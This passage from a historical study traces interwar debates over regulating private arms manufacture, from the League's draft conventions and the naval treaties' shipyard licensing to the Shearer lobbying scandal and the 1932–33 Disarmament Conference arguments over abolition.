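The League had meanwhile begun publishing figures on its own. In 1923 the Temporary Mixed Commission had considered what governments would gain by exchanging military information. It divided the facts into those already public, those that foreign general staffs had worked out for themselves and those that remained secret. An exchange would probably cover only the first group and part of the second, so the general staffs would learn very little. The Commission thought the benefit would be political, because agreed figures would remove some of the distrust that spying creates and make it possible "to nip in the bud any campaign started by an alarmist Press".

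That directly addresses the charges about war scares and false reports without requiring anyone to own or license a factory. But as in 1909, a government's figures about itself would help only if others believed them, and the League's yearbook was to draw "solely from official and public documents".

The yearbook still appeared, as did a companion on the arms trade. By 1932 both were in their eighth year and ran to more than 400 pages each, according to the publications list in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932). There was no equivalent volume on manufacture, so the imbalance Greece had complained of existed in practice, although the convention that would have made it compulsory never came into force.

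The League historian Andrew Webster argues in *Making Disarmament Work* (2005) that the collapse of the disarmament conference in the 1930s has overshadowed these early and often modest efforts, which deserve more credit than they usually get. He is persuasive about the yearbooks, since no earlier organization had gathered so many official figures on armaments in one place every year, but the manufacture convention is harder to count as an achievement.

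### The Special Commission and state factories

The Council's committee of inquiry wrote a preliminary draft in 1926 and then reconsidered it in light of governments' replies to a Council questionnaire. That December the Council created a Special Commission to turn the draft into a text an international conference could use, and invited the United States to join. The commission first met from 14 March to 25 April 1927, according to the US State Department's *Meeting of the Special Commission for the Preparation of a Draft Convention* (1927).

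The United States accepted on its own terms. It favoured publishing statistics for both private and government factories but would not agree to any international control of arms made in America, according to the Evening Post's *Qualified Support* (1927). Gibson, again its representative, told the Commission on its second day that he would insist on the same publicity for European state factories as for private firms. The British delegate did not object, but others replied that they had no authority to discuss state manufacture, and the Commission adjourned the debate, according to the Press Association's *Arms Manufacture*.

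Those delegates could make a respectable legal argument. The objection in Article 8 applied only to manufacture "by private enterprise", and the Commission's purpose was to carry out Article 8. But a convention limited to private firms would have repeated the trade convention's fault by putting a different group of states at a disadvantage. Governments that bought from companies would have had to reveal their purchases, while those that relied on their own arsenals would not.

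| What governments must publish | State that imports its arms | State that buys from private firms at home | State that uses its own arsenals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade only | Exposed | Hidden | Hidden |
| Trade and private manufacture | Exposed | Exposed | Hidden |
| Trade, private manufacture and state manufacture | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

Most large powers used both private firms and state arsenals, so under the middle row they could have hidden production by moving it from one to the other. That row would also have rewarded nationalization, since a government that took over its arms works could stop reporting their output. This should have alarmed anyone who wanted state control for the sake of disarmament. Only the last row gave Greece what it had asked for, and it also suited the Americans. But it amounted to asking every government to report its new weapons each year, which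 had very little to do with the misconduct of private firms.

Britain showed no wish to lead. Ministers had told Ponsonby in 1926 that the League's inquiry left no reason for Britain to act independently. Hansard (1927) records that when he asked in March 1927 whether Britain would propose total abolition, Locker-Lampson said it was too early to make specific proposals before the Special Commission had finished its work. The government would accept equal publicity if others did.

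Fear of Germany shaped France's approach. France had told the Assembly in 1920 and 1921 that it must be sure of the former enemies' disarmament before it reduced its own forces further. It had both a major private manufacturer, Schneider, and large state arsenals, so it would have had much to disclose under any rule that covered both. A government that thinks its neighbour is secretly rearming may badly want publicity, but it also has strong reasons not to disclose first.

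The smaller importing states had the clearest interest in the American position, because publishing production figures would expose the arms of producing states as well as their own. But publication would not guarantee them a supply of weapons in wartime, the problem Portugal and Romania had raised at Paris.

Delegates tried again in August 1928 but expressed "considerable divergences of view" and could not agree on a single text, Locker-Lampson told the Commons (Hansard, 1928). The US State Department privately thought that attending the next session in December would probably be futile, and would have preferred to postpone further meetings until agreement looked more likely (*The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Belgium (Gibson)*). A committee of experts went over the text again in March 1929.

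Later that year, the League issued the resulting draft convention for the "Supervision of the Private Manufacture and Publicity of the Manufacture" of weapons as document A.30.1929.IX. The title reflects the dispute. It limits supervision to private manufacture, but its phrase about publicity omits the word "private" and could therefore cover state factories as well.

The draft built on the trade convention's categories of arms. Private firms would need a licence from their own government to make weapons, and governments would publish information about production. No international body would inspect a factory or review a licence. After three years of work, the draft still did not settle whether state factories had to report on the same terms as private ones. Governments did not accept equal treatment in principle until the negotiations of 1934–35.

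### Why the draft waited

Britain had a Labour government from June 1929, and Labour MPs had been among the keenest critics of the arms firms. But the new Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, told the Commons in March 1930 that there were difficulties in accepting the draft "until agreement has been reached on the question of the general disarmament convention". According to Hansard (1930), the Assembly had likewise wanted the Special Commission to complete its text only after the Preparatory Commission, the League body drafting the general treaty, had finished.

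Under Wilson's draft of 1919, states would have given up private manufacture before they agreed on any reduction of armaments. By 1930 the order was reversed, and even the licensing of private firms had to wait for disarmament. Gibson had taken a position between the two in 1927, when he said that a manufacture convention would help towards the eventual limitation of armaments but did not suggest that limitation depended on it.

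Henderson did not explain the difficulties, but the dispute over state factories makes them fairly easy to guess. Once the publicity rules covered state arsenals, the manufacture convention would require governments to disclose much of what a general disarmament treaty was supposed to regulate. Few governments would want to publish their output before they knew how much their rivals would be allowed to make, or whether anyone would check the figures.

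The Preparatory Commission was divided over how to limit weapons. It voted sixteen to three, with six abstentions, to limit land armaments by capping each country's spending on them. It split nine to nine, with seven abstentions, on limiting the weapons directly. If the general disarmament treaty was only going to cap budgets, a separate convention requiring governments to publish numbers of guns would have demanded more openness than the treaty did.

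The spending limit in the draft treaty of December 1930 applied to the "upkeep, purchase and manufacture" of war material for land armaments, so a howitzer counted against the limit whether the government bought it from a company or made it in an arsenal. The diplomats who drafted the clause assumed they could limit armies without first deciding who should own the factories.

Webster's second study, *The transnational dream*, offers a broader explanation for the delay. The politicians, diplomats and soldiers who met year after year at Geneva gradually developed a sense of community, but it never overcame national interests, because the major powers always treated disarmament as a question of their own security. The manufacture draft fits this explanation well. The delegates could agree on categories and licences, which demanded little of their governments, but not on requiring the governments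 to disclose what they were making.

The Preparatory Commission finished its draft treaty on 9 December 1930, when the manufacture convention was still incomplete. When the Disarmament Conference opened in February 1932, its working papers included an extract on private manufacture from the Temporary Mixed Commission's 1924 report.

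## 1922–1930: how the naval treaties bound private shipyards

While the League's draft on private manufacture was on hold until a general disarmament treaty could be reached, the five largest naval powers had already agreed to limit their biggest warships. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 without first nationalizing their shipyards. The treaty's success suggests that disarmament did not require governments to take over the arms industry.

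The treaty capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships, in a ratio of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy. Capital ships were battleships and any other warships, except aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than eight inches in calibre. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Cruisers and smaller warships were limited to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked.

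Private yards built many of the ships that the treaty allowed. Of Britain's two new battleships, Armstrong built the *Nelson* on the Tyne and Cammell Laird built the *Rodney* at Birkenhead. Fanning (1994), in *Peace And Disarmament*, credits the treaty with slowing the race in capital ships, but adds that navies tried to get round it by building more powerful cruisers.

### A licence from the Admiralty

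A government could keep most of its treaty promises by limiting its own orders for ships. But the treaty also banned building oversized warships "within the jurisdiction of" any party, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. Britain would have been in breach if a British yard had built a 12,000-ton cruiser for a South American navy, even if the British navy had ordered nothing. Governments also had to tell each other the tonnage and starting date of any warship their yards were building for a foreign buyer.

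Leo Amery, a minister at the Admiralty, told the Commons in July 1922 that the government had no power to stop a private firm from building a ship of any size (Hansard, 1922). A treaty bound the British government, but the courts could not enforce it against private individuals until Parliament passed a law, as one of his successors later explained (Hansard, 1930). Parliament therefore passed the Treaties of Washington Act 1922.

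The Act made it illegal to build a warship, convert or arm another ship for war, or deliver the finished vessel without a licence from the Admiralty. Applicants had to submit whatever designs the Admiralty asked for. The Admiralty could send people into any shipyard with a warrant to search a ship. Under the clause printed in Hansard, it also had the final say on what counted as a warship. Offenders faced a fine of up to £100 or up to two years in prison, and directors and managers who knew of the offence were liable too. The fine was trivial compared with the price of a battleship, but the offender could also forfeit the ship.

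The treaty specified, to the ton, which licence applications to refuse, a detail that licensing schemes usually lack. But the Admiralty could refuse a licence only to enforce the treaty, a restriction Amery called essential. A firm that bribed officials or spread war scares would have kept its licence, so the Act did nothing about the "evil effects" that the League was supposed to prevent.

The Act also could not restrain the Admiralty, which could have licensed an oversized ship for its own fleet. Two MPs raised versions of this problem. Captain Elliot objected to leaving so much to the final decision of one department, and suggested a joint commission of inspection like the one the Allies had imposed on Germany. Colonel Wedgwood, a former warship designer, wanted the League to send experts through British yards, "even if they were Frenchmen or Germans", because he thought foreigners needed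 to trust the inspection as much as the British did. Neither proposal was adopted. Both men saw the bill as a first step towards abolishing private manufacture.

Elliot also pointed out that a determined firm could move to a country that had not signed the treaty. German engineers, for example, might set up yards in Spain and build for anyone. Vice-Admiral Hall replied that no responsible government could risk going further when so few countries had signed.

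Wedgwood was sure that ten or fifteen years earlier the arms firms would have killed such a bill by arguing that the Admiralty would pass one yard's secrets to another. The Auckland Star's *Washington Treaties* (1922) reported that this time the Commons gave it a unanimous second reading. Britain passed its law before the treaty came into force in August 1923. India adopted the same rule, with forfeiture, in *The Indian Naval Armament Act, 1923*, and Japan's Law No. 2 of 1924 required government permission to build warships. Amery expected the United States to legislate too, but did not think it had done so yet.

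### Why ships were easier to supervise

Lieutenant-Commander Kenworthy, another MP, tried to extend the licences to equipment that only a warship could use. The chairman ruled this out of order because the treaty did not cover it. Kenworthy protested that controlling ships was of little use while the manufacture of shells, torpedoes and mines went unrestricted, and that the firms making artillery and poison gas were under no control.

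He was right about the gap, but licensing those weapons would have been much harder. Only a few yards in each country could build a large warship. The trade body representing American naval shipbuilders in 1927 had three members. By contrast, a great many chemical works could make poison gas, and most of their output was for peaceful use.

Large ships were also built in the open and took years to finish, almost five in the case of the *Nelson* and *Rodney*. An attaché or a newspaper reader would probably have learned of an illegal battleship long before it could fight, which gave other governments time to protest or start building too. Spare manufacturing capacity also mattered less for navies than for armies, because a factory could turn out extra rifles within weeks of a war starting, while an empty slipway would take years to produce a large warship. Tonnage was harder to judge by sight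 than the number of ships, which is presumably why the Act let the Admiralty demand designs.

The last advantage was that navies were practically the only customers. A yard was unlikely to start a battleship without an order, and the order usually came from its own government, with money voted by the legislature. The licence only had to cover the remaining risk of a private sale abroad. The naval treaties are good evidence that private ownership need not prevent disarmament, but they applied to the weapon for which this was most likely to be true.

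### William Shearer at Geneva

In June 1927 Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. American shipbuilders had seen their orders fall sharply in 1926, and they calculated that restrictions on cruisers could cost them as much as $54 million, according to Fanning. On 17 March 1927 executives of three big yards, Bethlehem, Newport News and New York Shipbuilding (a subsidiary of American Brown Boveri), had hired William B. Shearer, a writer and lobbyist who campaigned for a larger navy.

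Shearer went to Geneva with press credentials from the *New York Daily News*. He gave reporters a daily anti-British bulletin and tables of gun calibres and tonnages from a booklet by the General Board, the US Navy's advisory committee of senior officers. He also claimed that Britain was already over its limit for capital ships. The *New York Times* repeated the claim, and the British formally protested it. The British delegates suspected that steel interests were paying him and obtained a file on him from Scotland Yard.

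The public learned of the arrangement in 1929, when Shearer sued the three shipbuilders for another $257,655 he said they owed him. He said he had spent sums "well up in six figures" to break up the conference, according to Time's *National Affairs*. President Herbert Hoover, who was trying to arrange a new naval conference, demanded an explanation from the firms. In *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction*, Hoover (1929) said that any American could engage in open propaganda, but that companies with a financial interest in warships should not secretly try to influence opinion or officials.

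Bethlehem's president, Eugene Grace, answered that the companies had hired Shearer to work at Geneva for $25,000, of which Bethlehem paid a third. They had also paid him $7,500 for earlier work promoting the merchant marine. Fanning mentions about $6,000 more in "hush money" in late 1928. Hoover said Shearer's complaint acknowledged a total of more than $50,000, while an Australian Press Association report from the Senate hearings gave a total of about £9,350, or roughly $45,000.

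A Senate subcommittee held hearings from September 1929 to January 1930. The companies insisted that they had sent Shearer only as an observer. Clinton Bardo of New York Shipbuilding said his firm had been unsure whether it could stay in shipbuilding and needed to know more than the newspapers reported about what the conference was likely to decide. According to Time, Senator William Borah, whose resolution had started the inquiry, asked, "Are they living in an intellectual cave?"

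Bardo's firm may well have wanted information, but the story that Shearer was hired as an observer is hard to believe in full. The companies had already paid him to promote the merchant marine, so the executives who hired him knew he was a campaigner. Charles Schwab, Bethlehem's chairman, called the hiring most unwise and said he had learned of it only months later. Grace said he had ended Bethlehem's connection with Shearer soon after finding out, in December 1927. Yet the United Press Association's *American Shipbuilders* reported that in March 1929 Shearer was still writing to the president of Newport News, boasting that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the Senate's handling of a bill for fifteen new cruisers. Fanning concludes from the shipbuilders' records that they paid Shearer as a lobbyist from 1926 to 1928 and got little for their money.

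The payments are therefore well established, but the claim that Shearer wrecked the conference is not. It came first from Shearer, while he was suing for a larger fee. According to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*, he withdrew it before the senators, saying that he did not claim to have broken up the conference and that no American delegate had wanted it to fail. The best witness for his influence is Wythe Williams of the *New York Times*, who wrote that if Shearer's job was to help wreck the conference, people at Geneva would think he had earned his money. But Williams was on good terms with Shearer and had printed Shearer's charge against the British, so he had some reason to think the bulletins mattered.

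Fanning finds that Shearer "made little real difference". He learned little of importance at Geneva and missed the biggest leak of the conference, which went to French journalists. A State Department investigation also found that he had little influence on the American delegates and their advisers.

### The admirals and the cruisers

The conference failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The British wanted fifteen heavy cruisers with eight-inch guns and fifty-five light ones with six-inch guns, about 600,000 tons in all. The Americans would not go above 400,000 tons. They also demanded parity with Britain and the right to put eight-inch guns on their cruisers, which the British wanted to restrict to a limited number of ships.

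The British figure of 70 cruisers came from the navy. Admiral Jellicoe explained that the battle fleet needed 25, which left 45 to protect trade. With 12 of those refitting or refuelling at any time, the rest would have to guard 80,000 miles of sea routes, or one ship for every 2,500 miles. Fanning remarks that this argument proved only that 70 cruisers would also be too few.

American officers were just as firm. When Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, drafted a cable suggesting fewer heavy cruisers, two admirals persuaded him not to send it. One of them, Frank Schofield, wrote that "we could quite well afford to break up the conference" rather than sacrifice national interests. In London, Winston Churchill and Admiral Beatty persuaded the Cabinet to oppose parity and to recall the British delegates just as they were nearing a compromise. President Coolidge told his Secretary of State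 that the United States should not deviate from its plan.

Historians differ somewhat on which of these failures mattered most. Fanning blames a lack of determination from Coolidge and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, who took little interest in the talks. *The First London Naval Conference, 1927–1930* (2024) stresses poor preparation, the prominence of naval officers in the American delegation, and Churchill's opposition to parity. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* gives the immediate cause as the American failure to win concessions on cruisers from Britain.

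Nationalizing the American yards would have removed the firms that hired Shearer, but not Schofield and Beatty, who already worked for the state. Shearer also supported his own government's position, partly with the navy's figures, so he had little need to change the delegates' minds.

Shearer's employers may have had more influence over what Congress bought. After Geneva the navy asked for 71 ships, and in February 1929 Congress approved fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier. Dorothy Detzer, a leading peace campaigner, partly blamed shipbuilders in need of contracts. Fanning thinks she underestimated how much the failed conference and a later Anglo-French naval deal had angered Congress. Shearer's boast to Newport News is poor evidence, since he was again telling a company that had paid him how valuable he was.

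The next conference opened in London in January 1930 and succeeded, even though the same shipyards were still privately owned and looking for work. Hoover and the new British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, both wanted a treaty, and their governments agreed that civilians should run the negotiations. Britain reduced its demand from 70 cruisers to 50 and accepted parity, while the Americans settled for 18 heavy cruisers instead of 21. The London Naval Treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan, and that summer the British government introduced a bill to implement the new limits. MacDonald had wanted to keep some battleship construction because of unemployment, and that pressure would have been at least as strong if the state had owned the yards.

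The scandal had, if anything, helped the treaty. Hoover privately called the case a "useful public example", and Fanning finds that it turned newspapers and Congress against the shipbuilders and their allies. But the case came to light only because Shearer quarrelled over his fee. Neither the League's proposals for publicity nor Britain's licensing law covered payments to lobbyists. Requiring companies to disclose such payments would have addressed Hoover's complaint more directly than a change of ownership. Even so, according to the League of Nations' *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933), four governments that wanted to abolish private manufacture cited the "well-known events" of 1927 in their case to the Disarmament Conference.

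## 1932–1933: the Disarmament Conference debates abolition

The League's Disarmament Conference opened at Geneva in February 1932. Within two weeks Spain proposed international control of arms manufacture, according to Papers Past's *Limiting Armaments*. In July the delegates told a committee to propose rules for the arms trade and for both private and state manufacture. Nobody could then object, as some had in 1927, that state arsenals lay outside the subject. In November the Bureau, the conference's steering group, decided to put the rules on manufacture in the disarmament treaty instead of in a separate convention that had to wait for the treaty.

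The League of Nations published the committee's progress report on 3 June 1933 as document Conf.D.160. Denmark, France, Poland and Spain had proposed to abolish private manufacture. Turkey wanted to internationalize all arms factories, including state-owned ones, and Persia would accept abolition only if state manufacture became international too. Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States opposed abolition. Governments had mostly avoided the question since 1919, but now both sides gave their reasons in writing.

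### What forty governments reported

In October 1932 Arthur Henderson, the president of the conference and a former British Foreign Secretary, sent four questions to every government invited. He asked whether anyone needed a permit to make arms, which works made them and who owned those works, how much they exported, and whether serving soldiers could take paid posts in arms firms. Forty governments replied.

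The League's Secretariat counted ten cases of state monopoly, nineteen in which private manufacturers needed a permit, two in which they only had to make a declaration and eleven in which they needed neither. Several countries appear in more than one group, and France appears in all four. The French state had held a monopoly of gunpowder and some explosives since 1797. A company needed a decree to make dynamite. It only had to notify the local prefect if it made guns of the patterns the French army used, and it could make guns of other patterns freely.

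The table compares each delegation's position with its country's arms industry. Spain did not answer the questions, but the Secretariat listed it among the countries that required permits.

| Delegation | Position | Arms industry at home |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Abolish private manufacture | 7 state works, 3 private firms; permits only for explosives |
| France | Abolish private manufacture | 41 state works, 107 private firms; rules vary by product |
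| Poland | Abolish private manufacture | State and private works; licence required |
| Spain | Abolish private manufacture | Permit required |
| Turkey | Internationalize all manufacture | State monopoly |
| Persia | Abolish only if state manufacture is internationalized | State monopoly |
| Belgium | Keep private manufacture | 3 state works and more private firms; declaration required |
| Britain | Keep private manufacture | State arsenals and dockyards, private firms not listed; permits under explosives, firearms and naval treaty laws |
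| Germany | Keep private manufacture | Mostly private firms with mainly civilian business; permit required |
| Italy | Keep private manufacture | Mostly private firms; licence required |
| Japan | Keep private manufacture | Mostly state works; permit required |
| United States | Keep private manufacture | 16 state works, 60 private firms; no federal permit |

A government's position on abolishing private manufacture did not depend only on who owned its country's arms factories. Japan opposed abolition even though most of its factories were already public. Denmark supported it, although anyone there could make guns without a permit and one private firm, the Dansk Rekylriffel Syndikat, exported more than 90 percent of its machine rifles every year from 1927 to 1931.

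The existing state monopolies were not evidence that abolition would work in a large industrial country. Panama and Venezuela had no arms factories. Lithuania reserved arms manufacture to the state but had only repair workshops. The state works in Portugal and Turkey produced only for their own countries' forces. The Secretariat also counted Greece as a pure monopoly, which looks like a mistake, since the Greek government had named an entirely private cartridge works in its reply.

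State ownership did not prevent arms exports. Norway's state munitions works at Raufoss exported 83 percent of its output in 1927 and 79 percent in 1928 because it was filling a large order for Turkey. France's state powder factories also sold to foreign governments.

The replies give more support to the worry that governments did not know what private firms were making. France could count exports through its customs service, but it wrote of total private production that "there is a complete absence of information on the subject". The Swiss government had no legal right to ask its firms for figures. Britain declined to list its private firms, saying that even Vickers-Armstrong did only part of its business in arms and that the smaller contractors changed from year to year. The Dutch would not give figures for private firms unless other governments did the same.

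Governments in this position could promise each other little about production. But Belgium, where most arms firms were private, claimed a "very accurate knowledge" of their output, because by law every gun had to pass through a testing centre at Liège before sale. If that was true, a government could find out what private firms made without nationalizing them. The claim covered only firearms, though, and a testing centre for aircraft or explosives would have been harder to run.

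The question about soldiers revealed less. Most governments barred men on active service from working for arms firms or said they would refuse permission. But Henderson had not asked about officers who were leaving the service, whom firms like Armstrong had wanted before 1914.

### Profit and misconduct

The four delegations that wanted abolition argued that an arms firm has to earn a return on its capital, so it needs demand for weapons to keep growing, and that this demand grows only in "an atmosphere of strained international relations". As examples, they quoted the untested charges of 1921 and alluded to the Shearer affair.

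They also had better evidence from a customer, the Latvian government, which had described its experience with arms firms to the League in 1926. It said the firms encouraged neighbouring states to compete in buying weapons. They advertised out-of-date arms dishonestly, sold them, and then offered improved ones, so governments built up stocks they did not need. The firms also acted together to keep prices high, especially for countries like Latvia that bought in small quantities.

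The passage names no firms, but unlike the 1921 list, it is first-hand testimony from a government. It supports the charge that arms firms exploited small buyers and played them off against each other. It does not show that firms needed demand to grow without limit, since a company with civilian business could presumably survive on steady replacement orders.

The six opposing delegations divided the alleged evils into misconduct by particular firms, such as interfering with the press or parliament, and the sale of arms to undesirable buyers. They argued that national law could deal with the misconduct and that rules for the arms trade could deal with the sales, which state factories might also make. The supporters of abolition answered that existing national laws protected a country's internal security but did not cover what its firms did abroad.

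The supporters had the stronger argument on this point. A sub-committee that spent the winter of 1932–33 on the details of regulation knew of no government that had ever withdrawn a manufacturer's licence for endangering good international relations. France proposed to the sub-committee that every country signing the treaty forbid collusion between arms licensees and newspaper managers, and bar anyone running a private firm with government arms contracts from sitting in a legislature. Some delegations, which the League of Nations report does not name, objected that each state should decide this for itself, that owners could hide behind anonymous holdings, and that making arms was a legitimate and honourable profession. These were probably the same delegations that trusted national law to punish misconduct. If so, they were unwilling to commit to what that law would contain.

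### Caps, replacements and inspection

The supporters' most direct argument linking ownership to disarmament was that a treaty limiting a country's guns would achieve little if the country could replace them however it liked. Replacements had to come from its own factories or from abroad, so they reasoned that once governments accepted limits, manufacture would no longer be a purely domestic matter. The opponents replied that effective limits would automatically reduce any harm done by arms manufacture, private or public.

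The supporters of abolition were right that limits must cover new weapons as well as existing ones. This means a treaty has to govern what factories deliver, but it doesn't require abolition, because a private factory can deliver a fixed number of guns as well as a state arsenal can. Private shipyards had worked under such limits since 1922. The sub-committee proposed extending the naval treaties' rule to other weapons, so that governments would neither order nor permit the manufacture of prohibited types. The opponents' answer was also incomplete, since firms that lost home orders might sell more abroad.

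Supporters of abolishing private manufacture also argued that it would make inspection easier. Many firms made weapons and civilian goods in the same works, and supporters feared that these firms could produce arms secretly even under strict international supervision. If only the state made arms, inspectors would know better where to look, and a weapon in a private factory would itself be evidence of a violation. Abolition would help less against a government that wanted to cheat, because that government would control all the legal factories and could tolerate illegal ones.

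Supporters argued that separating arms production from civilian production would also slow war expansion, the rapid increase in arms output when war comes. Mixed firms, they said, let industrial countries prepare in peacetime to use their factories for war immediately. After separation, civilian industry would have to start adapting once the fighting had begun.

The opponents valued mixed firms for much the same reason. Ordering from companies whose main business was civilian gave governments "an elastic source of supply", and without it they would have to keep state factories far larger than they normally needed. The two sides broadly agreed that mixed firms helped countries expand arms production quickly in war, but disagreed about whether countries should be able to do so. A government that expected to be attacked would be unlikely to see slower expansion as an advantage.

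To distinguish arms factories from civilian ones, supporters of abolition proposed that the state take over at the first step in production that made an article unfit for peaceful use. A steelworks could remain private, for instance, but the state would take over a shop that turned its steel into gun barrels. Most chemical production would also remain private.

This works reasonably well for artillery but badly for aircraft. Experts from France, Japan, Poland and Spain wanted the treaty's categories to include all aircraft and engines, while those from the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy wanted to include only machines made for armed forces. The experts decided this was a political question and did not settle it. A Soviet proposal to limit the capital invested in war industries met the same difficulty. Its critics pointed out that the same companies made tanks and tractors, or gun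 carriages and bicycles, and that nobody could say how much of their capital was for war.

The delegates had not settled what "private manufacture" meant either. The sub-committee's working definition, taken from the 1929 draft, excluded anything a private firm made "on the order and behalf of the State". Abolition under that definition would have let private companies go on filling their governments' orders, which in many countries were most of the business. The sub-committee put the phrase aside until it knew how the treaty would treat state factories.

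### What abolition would cost

Governments that abolished private manufacture would have had to buy out the existing firms or build new factories, in the middle of the Depression. Opponents said that many states could not afford this, and that it would raise military budgets and disrupt employment. Supporters answered that the factories a country still needed could stay open under new ownership, and that governments could spread the expense over several years. They added that some countries were spending just as much on subsidies to develop private arms industries. Neither side gave figures, so it is hard to tell whether cost was a serious obstacle or an excuse.

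Opponents also expected state factories to be harder to shrink. A private firm that lost arms orders could usually move its workers to other products, but a government had obligations to the people it employed. Supporters replied that, as far as they knew, workers' representatives were not the ones who pressed governments to keep arms factories open. This reply was incomplete, because a minister might keep a factory open for fear of unemployment even if no union asked, as MacDonald's wish to preserve some battleship construction in 1930 had shown.

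### The neutrality problem

In 1919 some importing states had feared losing their private suppliers. The opponents of abolition now turned this fear into an argument that a ban would increase armaments:

1. Under Article 6 of the thirteenth Hague Convention of 1907, private firms in a neutral country may supply a country at war, but the neutral government may not.
2. If states owned all the arms factories, a country at war could therefore get weapons only from its own factories and its allies.
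3. Countries that import their weapons would foresee this, and would use the years of peace to build up large stocks or set up factories of their own.

The supporters replied that importing countries already depended on foreign governments, because private factories exported arms only with their government's consent. This was truer of some countries than others. France could prohibit arms exports by decree, but Belgium told the conference that it had approved the 1925 trade convention, which was not in force, so that it could supervise its own exports if necessary.

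They also argued that the Hague rules were out of date. League members had promised to act against aggressors, and most governments had renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Pact of Paris of 1928, so a neutral government could no longer treat an aggressor and its victim alike. They thought private sales made matters worse because, while governments were trying to stop a war, firms would press them for permission to sell to one or both sides, on the excuse that foreign competitors would otherwise do so.

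That is a reasonable case for letting neutral governments help the victim, but it offers little reassurance to a small country that expects to be attacked. Other governments would first have to agree on who the aggressor was and then choose to send weapons, whereas under the old rules the country could at least try to buy them.

Finally, the supporters said that importers could not build up excessive stocks because the disarmament treaty would limit what they held. This would be true only if the treaty limited shells and cartridges as well as guns, and in early 1933 the conference had not decided how far to limit material. The treaty would also have to stop importers from building factories. The supporters conceded that importing countries were already building them, but said this had nothing to do with abolition.

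In March 1933, delegates asked how much of the treaty would still apply in wartime. Mr Carr, the British representative, thought there was general agreement that provisions such as licences and publicity would probably lapse. If a ban on private manufacture lapsed as well, firms in neutral countries could legally sell arms again, but after years of abolition there might be no such firms left. Captain Ruspoli of Italy warned against putting countries without arms factories in a worse position than those with factories or large stocks. The committee decided that wartime rules were outside its competence and passed the question on.

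The neutrality problem was the strongest objection the opponents raised, because it concerned how abolition would affect disarmament itself. Governments could have solved it by amending Article 6 or by guaranteeing supplies to a country under attack. But either solution needed another agreement, and the supporters of abolition did not propose one.

### The Turkish plan

Turkey accepted the criticism of private firms but thought state factories had much the same fault. The Turkish delegates argued that countries that made their own arms were bound to overdevelop the industry, whether through companies or arsenals. They held that no supervision could be effective while factories depended on private interests or on "the will of States".

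Turkey proposed to internationalize the capital of every arms factory in the world. Representatives of all countries would direct the factories, and each country's number of representatives would be proportional to the armaments the disarmament treaty allowed it. The directors would place factories where they made economic sense and close surplus ones. Countries could supervise one another's orders, perhaps through parliaments and workers' and peasants' organizations.

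The most original part of the plan was to make each centre specialize. One might produce only certain guns and another only certain ammunition, so that no state would have a complete range of arms factories on its territory. This partly answers the objection that a government could seize the international factories in its country when war broke out, since it would still need other countries to supply the arms or ammunition those factories didn't make.

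But a country under attack might also run out of shells within weeks if they came from a factory in the aggressor's territory, or from one that the aggressor could cut off. The plan did not explain how the directors would keep supplying a victim, or whether a factory owned jointly by all states would count as a neutral government's under the Hague Convention. It also left civilian industry alone, so a country with many engineering and chemical works could have built the arms factories it lacked much sooner than a country without such works.

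Representation in proportion to armaments would have given the most heavily armed states the most seats on the directing bodies, despite the plan's promise of "complete equality" in supervising orders. Turkey itself had a state monopoly but still bought munitions abroad, so it had good reason to want a say in foreign factories.

The committee never discussed any of this. It treated internationalization as closely linked to abolition and had decided not to debate the substance of either.

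### The vote of 22 February 1933

On 22 February 1933 the committee voted by a majority to ask the General Commission, the conference's main negotiating body, to decide whether to suppress private manufacture and whether to internationalize arms manufacture. The British representative had raised the two questions, and Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States formed the majority. All of them except Spain opposed abolition. Spain had proposed it, so the vote was probably not just an attempt to bury the idea. Thirty-six of the forty governments had dated their replies to Henderson's questions by then, but the committee did not wait to study them.

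The resolution described an answer to the two questions as "indispensable for the continuation of its work", and the opponents of abolition called a preliminary decision "a condition precedent to any useful work by this Committee" on manufacture. Both statements meant that the committee could not draft its rules until it knew whether private firms would continue to exist. A firm decision against abolition would have allowed the drafting to proceed just as well as a decision in favour.

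The countries that used the phrase "condition precedent" rejected the separate claim that disarmament could not work without abolition. Denmark, France, Poland and Spain came closer to making that claim. They wrote that licences and publicity could not remove the evil effects of private manufacture, and that governments must therefore consider abolition "simply to meet the requirements" of the disarmament treaty.

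Even these four did not hold to the claim consistently. In the sub-committee, the delegations that wanted abolition had agreed to a system of licences if the conference rejected abolition. In June the four joined Turkey in asking the General Commission whether abolition and internationalization were "expedient" to make limitation "more effective", which implies that limitation could have some effect without them. Only Turkey wrote of a strict necessity, calling internationalization "the only means" of regulating manufacture, and in its view national ownership was not enough either.

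The narrower claim that the committee could not go on with its work was also exaggerated. The sub-committee had worked since October without an answer. It had agreed that private firms should need a licence to make weapons of war, and had agreed unanimously that any international supervision the treaty created should cover arms manufacture. This was a considerable change from 1924, when the League's experts wanted only national control. Other groups continued drafting rules for the arms trade and categories of weapons after the vote.

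Some of the sub-committee's remaining disputes would have continued even if the conference had rejected abolition. Members disagreed about whether each government should design its own licences or follow an international system, and about whether a licence should state the exact quantity of arms a firm could make. The United States had instructed its delegate in January that any licensing should stay under each country's domestic control, according to the US State Department's *List of Papers*.

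### Limits first, or factories first

In March 1933 MacDonald, by now head of a coalition government, presented a British draft of the whole treaty to the conference. On 27 May the French delegation proposed adding a chapter on manufacture, the most detailed scheme from any supporter of abolition. It would have given every country a quota for each important type of weapon, covering both imports and production for its own use. Factories could also have produced for export, but only up to a set percentage above the home quota.

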